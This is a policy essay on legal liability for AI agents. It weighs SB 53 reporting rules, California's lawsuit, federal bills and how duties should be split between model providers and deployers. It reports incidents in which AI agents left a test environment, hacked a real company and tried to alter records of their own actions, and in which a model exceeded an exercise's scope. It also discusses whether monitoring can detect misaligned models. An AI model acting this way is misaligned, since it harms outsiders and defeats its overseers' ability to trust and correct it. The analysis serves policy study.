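The first three require actual harm, and the breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The fourth does not require harm, but the deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

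Arnold and Llerena thought the condition about evaluations was arguably met, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment and had not meant to provoke an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception, because nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The later finding that agents tried to alter the records of their own actions makes deception much easier to argue. The condition of increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to satisfy, and could still mean there was no duty to report, because the actual harm fell far short of mass injury or a billion-dollar loss.

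The July 2025 version of the bill would have made this an easier case. It made deception reportable without proof of increased catastrophic risk, loss of control reportable if it damaged property, and theft of model weights reportable even if nobody was harmed. Legislators narrowed these categories in response to opposition.

The narrower wording is also hard to apply, because a developer may need a long investigation to establish whether its model deceived it and what that implies about future catastrophes. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reporting is supposed to produce this information, so a company should not need to have it before the duty to report begins. They would make loss of control and stolen weights reportable even without harm, and add events that reveal unexpected capabilities or serious security failures.

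Even a mandatory report would not have revealed much, because it needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. It would not necessarily have included the warnings that OpenAI missed in May and June. The Act also gives the Office of Emergency Services no investigative powers to request more information.

### California's lawsuit

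On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the breach. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. The state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and alleges that OpenAI stonewalled its investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

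These accusations concern how carefully OpenAI behaved, which SB 53 regulates only through the company's own framework. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit is based on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law. Both are older than SB 53, which leaves such laws in force.

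The remedies may explain why the state chose the Unfair Competition Law. It allows a penalty of only $2,500 per violation, but the state is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any resulting profits. SB 53 offers only the civil penalty for a breach of its publishing and reporting rules. The older law is also not limited to companies that train frontier models, so in principle the state could use it against a reckless deployer.

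The complaint also alleges, Xinhua reports, that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests. OpenAI admitted this to investigators but had made only 27 of the cases public. If that is right, nearly all of them may have fallen outside SB 53's reporting duty, because an incident that hurt nobody is reportable only if it meets the conditions for deception. Even then, the report goes to the state, not the public.

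### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 also require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. According to Arnold and Llerena, both measures define these incidents exactly as SB 53 does. Developers therefore don't have to apply three different tests to each incident, but an incident that isn't harmful enough to be reportable in California isn't reportable in the other two states either.

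The RAISE Act was stricter when New York's legislature first passed it in 2025. That version prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. At the time, the Forum considered it unclear whether New York would amend the bill to align it more closely with California's law. The two laws now match at least in how they define an incident.

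A federal law could displace all three state frontier laws. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create federal requirements for frontier models (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would override state laws on developing models for three years, but not laws on using or deploying them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft's wording could pre-empt all three laws.

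Under such a division, states could no longer impose the duties they have chosen to place on developers, but they could still regulate deployers like the wholesaler. A state that wanted to address loss of control would have to start with deployers.

Later proposals put more emphasis on developers' conduct. In July, Rep. Trahan's office announced the FRONTIER Act, a transparency and accountability bill for the largest developers, and cited a model that had broken out of its developer's test environment. In September, senators were negotiating a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also override state AI laws, so California would lose its disclosure law, but developers would have to meet the kind of safety standard that SB 53 lacks.

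Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026, and the three state laws still stood. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

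## Would duties on the provider alone be enough?

SB 53 puts duties only on companies that train frontier models, and the bills before Congress concentrate on the same companies. A legislature could go further and make the model provider alone responsible for preventing loss of control. The provider would have to meet a demanding safety standard, while the furniture wholesaler and the software company that sold it the bookkeeping agent would have no duties.

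### The case for the provider

Under hosted access, only the model provider can retrain a model or withdraw it from everyone. If the model behind the bookkeeping agent tends to use any credential it finds, one correction protects every business that rents the model. The provider also knows more about the model than anyone else and can spread the cost of studying it over all its customers.

Most agents run on very few models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Nearly all of them used OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, so duties on three companies would reach almost the whole list. The Index leaves out specialised products such as bookkeeping agents, which may depend less on these three companies. But a small software company is far more likely to rent or download a model than to train one.

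Regulators can monitor a handful of companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which one research organisation assessed the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The EU's AI Office has about five employees for each of the 24 companies that signed the Code of Practice, even if many of those employees work on other subjects. But in a 2025 McKinsey survey cited by Staufer and colleagues, 62% of respondents from 1,993 companies said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, which is already far too many companies to inspect.

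Companies that train models also disclose more about their agents than other companies do. The Index has eight safety fields for each agent, 240 in all, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of them. Only four agents, all from model providers, had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Enterprise products, which a wholesaler would be most likely to buy, had the most gaps, with 66% of their safety fields empty. An empty field means only that the researchers found no public information, and the company may still have done testing.

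The worst risks may also arise before any customer is involved. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through Anthropic's own use than through customers' use. If that is right, duties on deployers could not cover the most dangerous cases.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed a test that helps explain why the provider is an attractive choice. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. The law should therefore make the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented an accident at the lowest cost, pay for it. That party will then, out of self-interest, take any precaution that costs less than the accidents it prevents, and no regulator has to work out what the precaution should be.

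Imagine that the model's habit of using stray credentials costs each of 25,000 businesses an average of £400 a year, or £10 million in total. Each business could prevent its loss with stricter controls, but these would cost £500 a year, more than the average loss. If the provider could train the habit away for £2 million a year, it would be the cheapest cost avoider by a wide margin. Making it pay for the losses would give it a good reason to spend the £2 million.

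Now suppose the danger is a bank login with no payment limit. A clerk at the wholesaler can set a limit in ten minutes. The provider doesn't know the account exists, and could offer the same protection only by building a model that never makes a serious mistake with money. The wholesaler is therefore the cheapest cost avoider for this accident.

Calabresi's test therefore favours the provider for faults in a model that many customers share, but it doesn't favour the same party for every kind of accident. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff asked which party was best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. Their test is close to the principle that responsibility should follow knowledge and means, but in the bookkeeping case different companies have the knowledge and the means.

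Calabresi also argued that when nobody can tell who the cheapest cost avoider is, the law should put the cost on whoever can most easily persuade or pay the right party to act. This is a better argument for putting the cost on the provider, because the provider can influence the terms under which everyone uses its hosted model. It could, for example, charge less for agents that cannot make large payments without approval.

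The incentive works only if the provider pays. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. No company could pay in full for a catastrophe, so the threat of liability is too weak a deterrent. For the gravest risks, the case for holding the provider responsible has to rest on duties that apply before anything goes wrong.

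### Settings that the provider cannot foresee

A provider cannot anticipate every tool, credential and setting its model will encounter. A system that works in one office can fail in another. Gardhouse and colleagues report that when Anthropic repeated its vending-machine experiment with better models and oversight tools, the results in its own offices improved substantially. But at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

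A supporter of provider-only duties can reply that the provider can test the model in typical settings and set conditions for its use in other settings, so it doesn't need to foresee everything. Since a few popular products account for much of the use, the provider could test its model inside each of them. It could also forbid customers from connecting an agent to a bank account without a payment limit, and cut off any who did.

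Testing typical settings would help, but it would leave many untested. A product with 12 optional tools has 4,096 possible combinations, even before counting different choices of credentials. Staufer and colleagues argue that providers don't know enough about deployment to test agents properly at the model level, and warn that documents about the model alone may give regulators and buyers false assurance.

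Conditions of use also work only if customers obey them. The provider may be able to see that a product offers the model a payment tool, but not what the bank login permits, so it would probably discover a breach only after money had gone missing. Under a provider-only law, a condition requiring the wholesaler to set a payment limit would still be a duty on the deployer, but the provider would write it and no public authority could enforce it against the wholesaler.

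Sometimes the organisation running the agent can also act faster than the provider. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 ran without its usual cyber safeguards and with internet access that the UK's AISI had deliberately given it. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. It was Anthropic's job to change the model's tendency to do this, but AISI could remove the opportunity itself, and it no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

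Rules that a provider applies to everyone can also block useful work. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien note in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that safeguards on leading commercial models hindered Hugging Face's defence against OpenAI's agents. A request to analyse an attack can look much like a request to carry one out, and the provider often lacks the context to tell them apart.

### A model that its own maker cannot verify

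Provider duties also depend on the provider being able to tell whether its model is safe. Anthropic's August report is an unusually detailed attempt to show this. It makes eight main claims about the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour. The report also lists several ways it could be wrong. For instance, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

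METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk from its models in July was low. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, and they put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training.

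The reviewers found Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A regulator or customer who read only the public report would have formed too favourable an impression.

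Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. This makes the criticism more credible. However, the reviewers had no access to the data underlying Anthropic's argument, so they could find the argument weak but could not say whether the models were misaligned.

A judgment that risk is low because capabilities are limited also goes out of date quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the length of tasks models can complete, mostly in software, is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would have grown by a factor of about 2.5 between mid-July and early December. Longer tasks don't translate directly into greater danger, but METR's main reason for reassurance is getting weaker.

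This is a reason to require providers to restrict or hold back models they cannot vouch for, not to move the duty to the wholesaler, which knows far less about the model than Anthropic does. It is also a reason to want precautions that still work when the provider is wrong. A payment limit, for example, protects the wholesaler whether or not the model is aligned. Such precautions are more important because many customers rely on the same few models, so an undetected fault reaches every customer, just as a correction does. Staufer and colleagues describe this shared reliance as a potential single point of failure.

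### Commercial pressure

A provider that assesses its own model also profits from releasing it. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told her that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees who understand the implications of a release said they feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several felt that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

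OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the training of a recent model to improve security. Mills's article cannot show how common the doubts are, since worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But her sources know about models that outsiders have never seen. She also reports a debate about whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies. If the companies kept them internal, the provider would be the only party left to hold a duty, and Anthropic told her that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

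The companies' conduct offers evidence on both sides. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). No law required it to. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report. By early September, OpenAI was ready to announce a broad release of Astra, with the strongest hacking abilities initially limited to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) points out that both companies were then trying to convince investors of their growth and governments of their safety.

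Anthropic's first account of its own incidents was more lenient than the evidence warranted. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. One is that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. Anthropic later retreated from that position. Another is that its revised safety policy dropped a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded that the company could have handled the letter better. He defended the policy change as necessary flexibility and argued that Anthropic's commercially costly safety measures far outweighed the items on Calvin's list. Anthropic's later research corrected the record, which counts in its favour, but the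 original error happened to suit the company.

A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) says companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. A binding duty on all providers would ease this pressure, because a cautious company would fall less far behind by waiting. Commercial pressure is therefore a weak argument against giving providers duties, though it is a strong argument against letting them judge themselves.

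### Who checks the provider

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Amodei has called for mandatory government vetting of the most advanced systems before release. He has also proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, as some banks have supervisors working alongside their staff. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun to do this. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, reports that six METR employees received nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR employees' risk analysis.

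Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies. Anthropic can also revoke whatever authority it has given METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. A law could fix that problem by giving inspectors a right of access, and it could also set independence rules like those for auditors.

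Confidentiality is harder to deal with. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators were free to publish their overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. That may be true, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, as it did before.

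Even so, outside scrutiny has already made a difference. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic discovered its fourth cybersecurity incident while gathering transcripts to share with METR. METR also saw extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company has an interest in deciding that it has not reached such a threshold.

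Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditors have much to audit. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may mean only that the model learned to do well on the test. This is a serious objection to certifying that a model is safe, but it has less force against checking what a company does. An inspector could have noticed that OpenAI was running its July test without the monitoring it used elsewhere, even with no theory of alignment.

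Covino and colleagues recommend both kinds of check, as well as independent verification. They want a common standard for reporting the risks of models that companies use internally, and compulsory safety cases for high-stakes deployments. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Given Cotra's objection, regulators could enforce the reporting standard sooner than they could reliably judge the safety cases.

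### Would deployers become careless?

People tend to take less care when someone else answers for the consequences, which economists call moral hazard. If the law made only the provider responsible, the wholesaler might stop checking its agent's payments.

But the wholesaler can still lose its own money even if it has no legal duty. PocketOS had strong commercial reasons to look after its customers' bookings, yet it had no recent backup outside Railway. Its founder thought he was better protected than he was, and a legal duty would have helped only if it had led him to check.

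The incentive is much weaker when other people bear the loss. Suppose the bookkeeping agent's errors cost the wholesaler £100 a year and its suppliers £600, and that a regular check costing £300 a year would prevent them all. The check would save £400 a year overall but leave the wholesaler £200 worse off. The provider cannot make the check because it doesn't know which payments are wrong. In a severe loss-of-control event, nearly all the harm would fall on outsiders, so a deployer that considered only its own losses would take too little care.

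There is little evidence about how deployers behave, but Staufer and colleagues show how much some products leave up to them. Platforms on which businesses build their own agents, including Zapier and Salesforce, generally offer guardrails as optional extras. HubSpot's platform requires human approval for an agent's actions by default, but agents that start automatically can work without it. A hurried customer may never revisit these settings, so a safe default could prevent many careless mistakes. In many products, the software company chooses the default, and a law that covered only the model provider would not require that company to choose a safe one.

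### What provider duties leave open

Strong duties on providers could ensure that they test their models before release, monitor their own use of them, tell customers about known problem behaviors and withdraw hosted models that turn out to be dangerous. No other party can make up for a provider's failure to do these things. If Anthropic is right that the gravest risk comes from a provider's own use of its models, these duties also matter most for preventing a catastrophe.

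Duties on the provider alone would not be enough in the case of the bookkeeping agent. The software company could still legally give the agent a payment tool with no approval step, and the wholesaler could still legally connect it to an account with no limit. Contracts and self-interest would prevent some of this, but they would be least reliable where suppliers or other outsiders would bear the loss. And if the provider had released the model's weights, it could not withdraw the model from the wholesaler.

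## Would duties on the deployer alone be enough?

A legislature could instead put the whole duty on the organisation that uses the agent. The furniture wholesaler would then be responsible for everything its bookkeeping agent did. The model provider and the software company would owe only what they had promised in their contracts.

### The party that puts the agent to work

The wholesaler decided to have an agent pay its bills, though it could have continued to employ a bookkeeper. It also connected the accounts, and it keeps the money that the agent saves. The model provider made none of these choices. Brinsa (2026) argues in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that an agent's practical power comes from the access that people and organisations give it. An agent may plan its own steps, but it can use only credentials that somebody created, even if nobody meant the agent to have them,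 as at PocketOS.

Duties on deployers could also put pressure on the companies that supply them. A wholesaler that had to pay for its AI agent's mistakes would look for a product with approval steps, and the software company selling that product would in turn want a better-behaved model. No regulator would need to understand how the model was trained. But this works only if buyers can tell a safer product from a riskier one. Trials and public rankings are much better at revealing large differences between products than at revealing rare failures.

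Regulating uses also lets a university or start-up train and study a model without a safety plan, because the duties begin only when someone deploys it. The rules could be strict for an agent that moves money and lighter for one that drafts letters, even if both ran on the same model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, reasoned similarly about Rytr, an AI writing tool that could generate fake reviews. When it set aside its order against the company in December 2025, it observed that "almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses", according to Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence*.

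A law that put duties only on deployers would still cover some of what model providers do. OpenAI was both the model provider and the deployer in its July test, so the law could apply to that test if testing counted as use. But the law would cover only OpenAI's own use of the model and would not require the company to correct the model for its customers.

### What Andrew Ferguson argues

At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson objected to companies that talk about AI agents as if they were people. He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks, "what do we do about the tool?" He saw no need for new laws until existing consumer protection and product liability law had proved insufficient. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, calls his remarks the clearest message yet from an administration official on responsibility for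 agents.

Brinsa reports that Ferguson also claimed that when AI companies said a system had escaped human control, the audit trails later showed it had followed instructions. The 2026 incidents don't fit this claim well. OpenAI told its agents to solve hacking tasks in a closed environment, but nobody told them to break into Hugging Face or alter the records of their own actions. Ferguson's main conclusion doesn't depend on this claim, though, because a company can have a duty to control a tool that behaves unexpectedly, particularly if the company knew it might.

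Ferguson does not seem to support placing duties on deployers alone. The FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, and plans to seek testimony from executives at leading AI developers, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. Ferguson also suggested in Austin that the agency's powers over companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers.

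His position in the Rytr case was similar. As a commissioner in 2024, he dissented from the original action, arguing that the provider of a tool with lawful uses should be responsible for a customer's misuse only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will break the law. On the same day, he supported a case against DoNotPay, which the FTC accused of deceiving consumers about what its AI could do. Ferguson seems to base responsibility on what a company knew and did, regardless of its place in the supply chain.

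These remarks also have limited legal weight. No rule or court decision supports them, and in April Ferguson told lawmakers that the FTC should not become an overarching AI regulator (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*).

Other members of the administration put more weight on developers. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new rules. Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was to make "the creators" liable. So the administration's preference for lawsuits over regulation does not settle whether the developer or the business user should pay.

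### How the law already reaches deployers

Courts have been unsympathetic to organisations that blame their software. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt $812.02 in damages and fees, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). The tribunal held Air Canada, the deployer, to what its chatbot had told him, as it would have for any page of the airline's website.

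In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, explains that the court rejected the defence that users could check the answers, and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. The decision is less helpful for dividing responsibility between providers and deployers, because Google both develops and deploys the AI.

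Contract law can bind a deployer to its agent's decisions too. Reed and colleagues cite a model law on automated contracting from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law. It makes the user of an automated system responsible for the system's transactions, unless the other side knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. If the wholesaler's agent ordered 60 sofas instead of 50, the wholesaler would probably have to pay for them. If it ordered 60,000, the wholesaler probably wouldn't have to, because the manufacturer should have suspected a mistake.

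Regulated businesses also answer to their regulators. UK rules on financial services and data protection apply to firms whether an employee or an AI system does the work, and the EU AI Act will add specific duties for deployers of high-risk systems from December 2027. Reed and colleagues explain that this approach is harder to apply to agents because the firm sets the goal but the agent chooses the means, so the firm may not be able to predict the act it has to answer for. An agent is also harder to predict than an employee because it doesn't reason as a person does.

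US hacking law has a more basic gap, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires someone to access a computer intentionally. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee in the autumn that civil and criminal hacking laws are poorly equipped for agents. If the wholesaler's agent broke into a supplier's computer to find a missing invoice, a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone at the wholesaler intended it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned in a Bloomberg interview that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, with nobody liable.

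*Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks, rather than pursuing deployers harder. Two proposals in Congress also target developers, according to Stanciuc. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, which would cover cases where nobody was negligent.

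### California's AB 316

Under AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The law therefore covers the model provider, which developed the model, the software company, which turned it into a product, and the wholesaler, which used it. A bank or a data host may have done none of these things and could then still argue that somebody else's agent was to blame.

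Suppose a payment goes astray and a supplier sues the wholesaler in California. The wholesaler can't argue in its defense that the agent acted on its own. It can still argue that it could not have foreseen the error, or that something else caused the loss. It can also point to the software company's failure to provide an approval step. The law, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still allows evidence about "the comparative fault of any other person or entity". If the supplier sues all three companies, each can blame the others, but none can use the agent's autonomy as a defense.

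Legislators added that protection late, through clarifying amendments in September 2025, according to a California Legislature analysis. The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system, including evidence on foreseeability and the fault of others.

AB 316 stops defendants from avoiding responsibility by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but it does not decide which company should bear that responsibility. It probably changes fewer outcomes than its subject suggests. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had used the autonomy defence successfully, and gave Air Canada as an example of a failed attempt. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The injured supplier must still prove its whole case, which may require records that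 only the defendants hold.

### What contracts leave with the deployer

Contracts often move losses towards the deployer even where the law does not. In 2025, the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic largely disclaimed warranties about how their services would perform, and generally capped liability at about what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. Both companies promised to defend business customers against certain claims, mainly that the service infringed someone's intellectual property, but that promise did not cover losses such as those from a customer's agent emptying a bank account.

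The wholesaler's contract would usually be with the software company, not the model provider, and it may include the same kind of cap. If the wholesaler pays £6,000 a year for its agent and the agent sends £40,000 to the wrong company, the wholesaler could recover at most £6,000 under such a cap, even if the software company's design was entirely at fault. The software company could then try to recover that money from the model provider, but only within the limits of their contract.

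Large customers can negotiate better terms, and courts in some countries can refuse to enforce an unreasonable liability cap. A cap also binds only the parties to the contract, so a supplier that lost money could still sue the model provider. Even so, a small deployer is likely to bear most of its own losses already. A law that put all the duties on deployers would remove one of the few remaining reasons for the companies above them in the supply chain to take care.

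### Duties without the means to meet them

The wholesaler can easily limit what its agent may do, but it can't retrain a hosted model or verify one through trials. If the law also held an honest wholesaler responsible for the model's propensities, it would have to either stop using the agent or accept a risk it could not measure or reduce.

Businesses can decline to deploy a model, and a law that made more of them consider doing so might prevent some harm. But 25,000 businesses would each have to judge the same model separately, with less information than the company that trained it. Many would misjudge it, and one business's correct refusal would not protect the other businesses' suppliers.

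Small firms also can't pay for large disasters. Suppose the agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing £50 million of damage to outsiders, and a precaution costing £3,000 a year would prevent it. The expected damage is £5,000 a year, so the precaution is worth taking. But if the wholesaler has only £2 million in assets, the most it can lose is £2 million. Its expected loss is therefore £200 a year, and liability alone gives it no financial reason to spend the £3,000. The legal scholar Steven Shavell described this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. It affects model providers too, but a company with billions in assets would take the whole £50 million into account.

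Compulsory insurance, as for cars, would help with ordinary losses. An insurer could refuse to cover an agent that has no payment limit, and it would see claims from many businesses. However, it would have as much trouble as anyone else estimating how often rare failures happen. A fault in a popular model could also produce thousands of claims in the same week, and insurers depend on most customers not having accidents at once.

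### The moral crumple zone

A duty placed on an organisation often ends up with an employee. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person, usually the nearest human operator, absorbs the blame for a failure they may have had little control over. This protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

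One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish does not deny those mistakes, but she points out that pilots had less practice in manual flying because of automation, and then had to take control at a very difficult moment. She finds a similar pattern in the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, where control-room instruments misled the operators whom investigators later criticised.

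The wholesaler's clerk could easily end up in the same position. Suppose the clerk has to check 200 payments a day, at 30 seconds each, and the agent makes a serious error once in 23,500 payments. The checks would take 100 minutes a day, and the clerk would click "approve" for nearly six months, on average, before meeting a bad payment. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people in this role stop judging for themselves and rubber-stamp what the AI suggests. When the bad payment went through, the records would show that a human had approved it.

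A deployer-only law could make this worse, because the easiest way for a business to show that it oversees its agent is to put somebody's name on each approval. A better test would be whether the clerk had enough time and information to catch the error. The law might also have the agent hold only unusual payments for approval, so that the clerk reviews five a day instead of 200.

The comparison is weaker for the wholesaler itself. Unlike a pilot in an emergency, it had months to decide whether to buy the agent and what access to give it. Elish's argument is a good reason not to blame people for what they could not control, but it doesn't excuse a business for skipping precautions it could have taken.

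### How a weak standard can lower safety

Duties on downstream companies can also change how the model provider behaves. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with a game between two companies. The "generalist" creates a general-purpose model, like the model provider. The "domain specialist" adapts it for a particular use, so it corresponds to the software company rather than the wholesaler, unless the wholesaler builds its own agent. The game has five steps:

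1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies bargain over how to share the revenue.
3. The generalist decides how much safety to build into the model, or drops out.
4. The specialist decides how much safety to add, or drops out. If either company drops out, both get nothing.
5. The product goes on sale, and the companies divide the revenue as agreed.

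In the simplest version, safety is a single number and revenue rises in proportion to it. Let β₀ be the level of safety after the generalist's work, β₁ the final level, and δ the generalist's share of the revenue. With the remaining constants set to 1, the generalist's profit is δβ₁ − β₀², and the specialist's is (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)². The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last.

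Suppose the companies share revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds safety until a little more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Each adds 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.50, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

Now the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49, slightly less than the market already provides. The generalist can foresee that if it invests nothing, the specialist will still supply all 0.49 itself, because doing so costs 0.2401 and the specialist's half of the revenue is 0.245. The generalist therefore stops investing, since it loses only 0.005 in revenue and saves its entire safety budget of 0.0625. The product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

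Without the legal minimum, the generalist would not gain from this strategy. The specialist would add only its usual 0.25, which would halve the generalist's revenue. The minimum guarantees that the specialist will do the work instead.

The table applies the same formulas to other rules, with revenue still shared equally.

| Minimum safety level | Generalist's contribution | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
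|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the generalist, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A fall of 0.01 is small, but with an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, by as much as a quarter. Below 0.375, the generalist does better by continuing to invest. Above 0.50, the rule raises safety, although the specialist pays most of the cost. The model therefore shows that rules for downstream companies can backfire if the standard is slightly weaker than what the companies would have done anyway, not that they always do.

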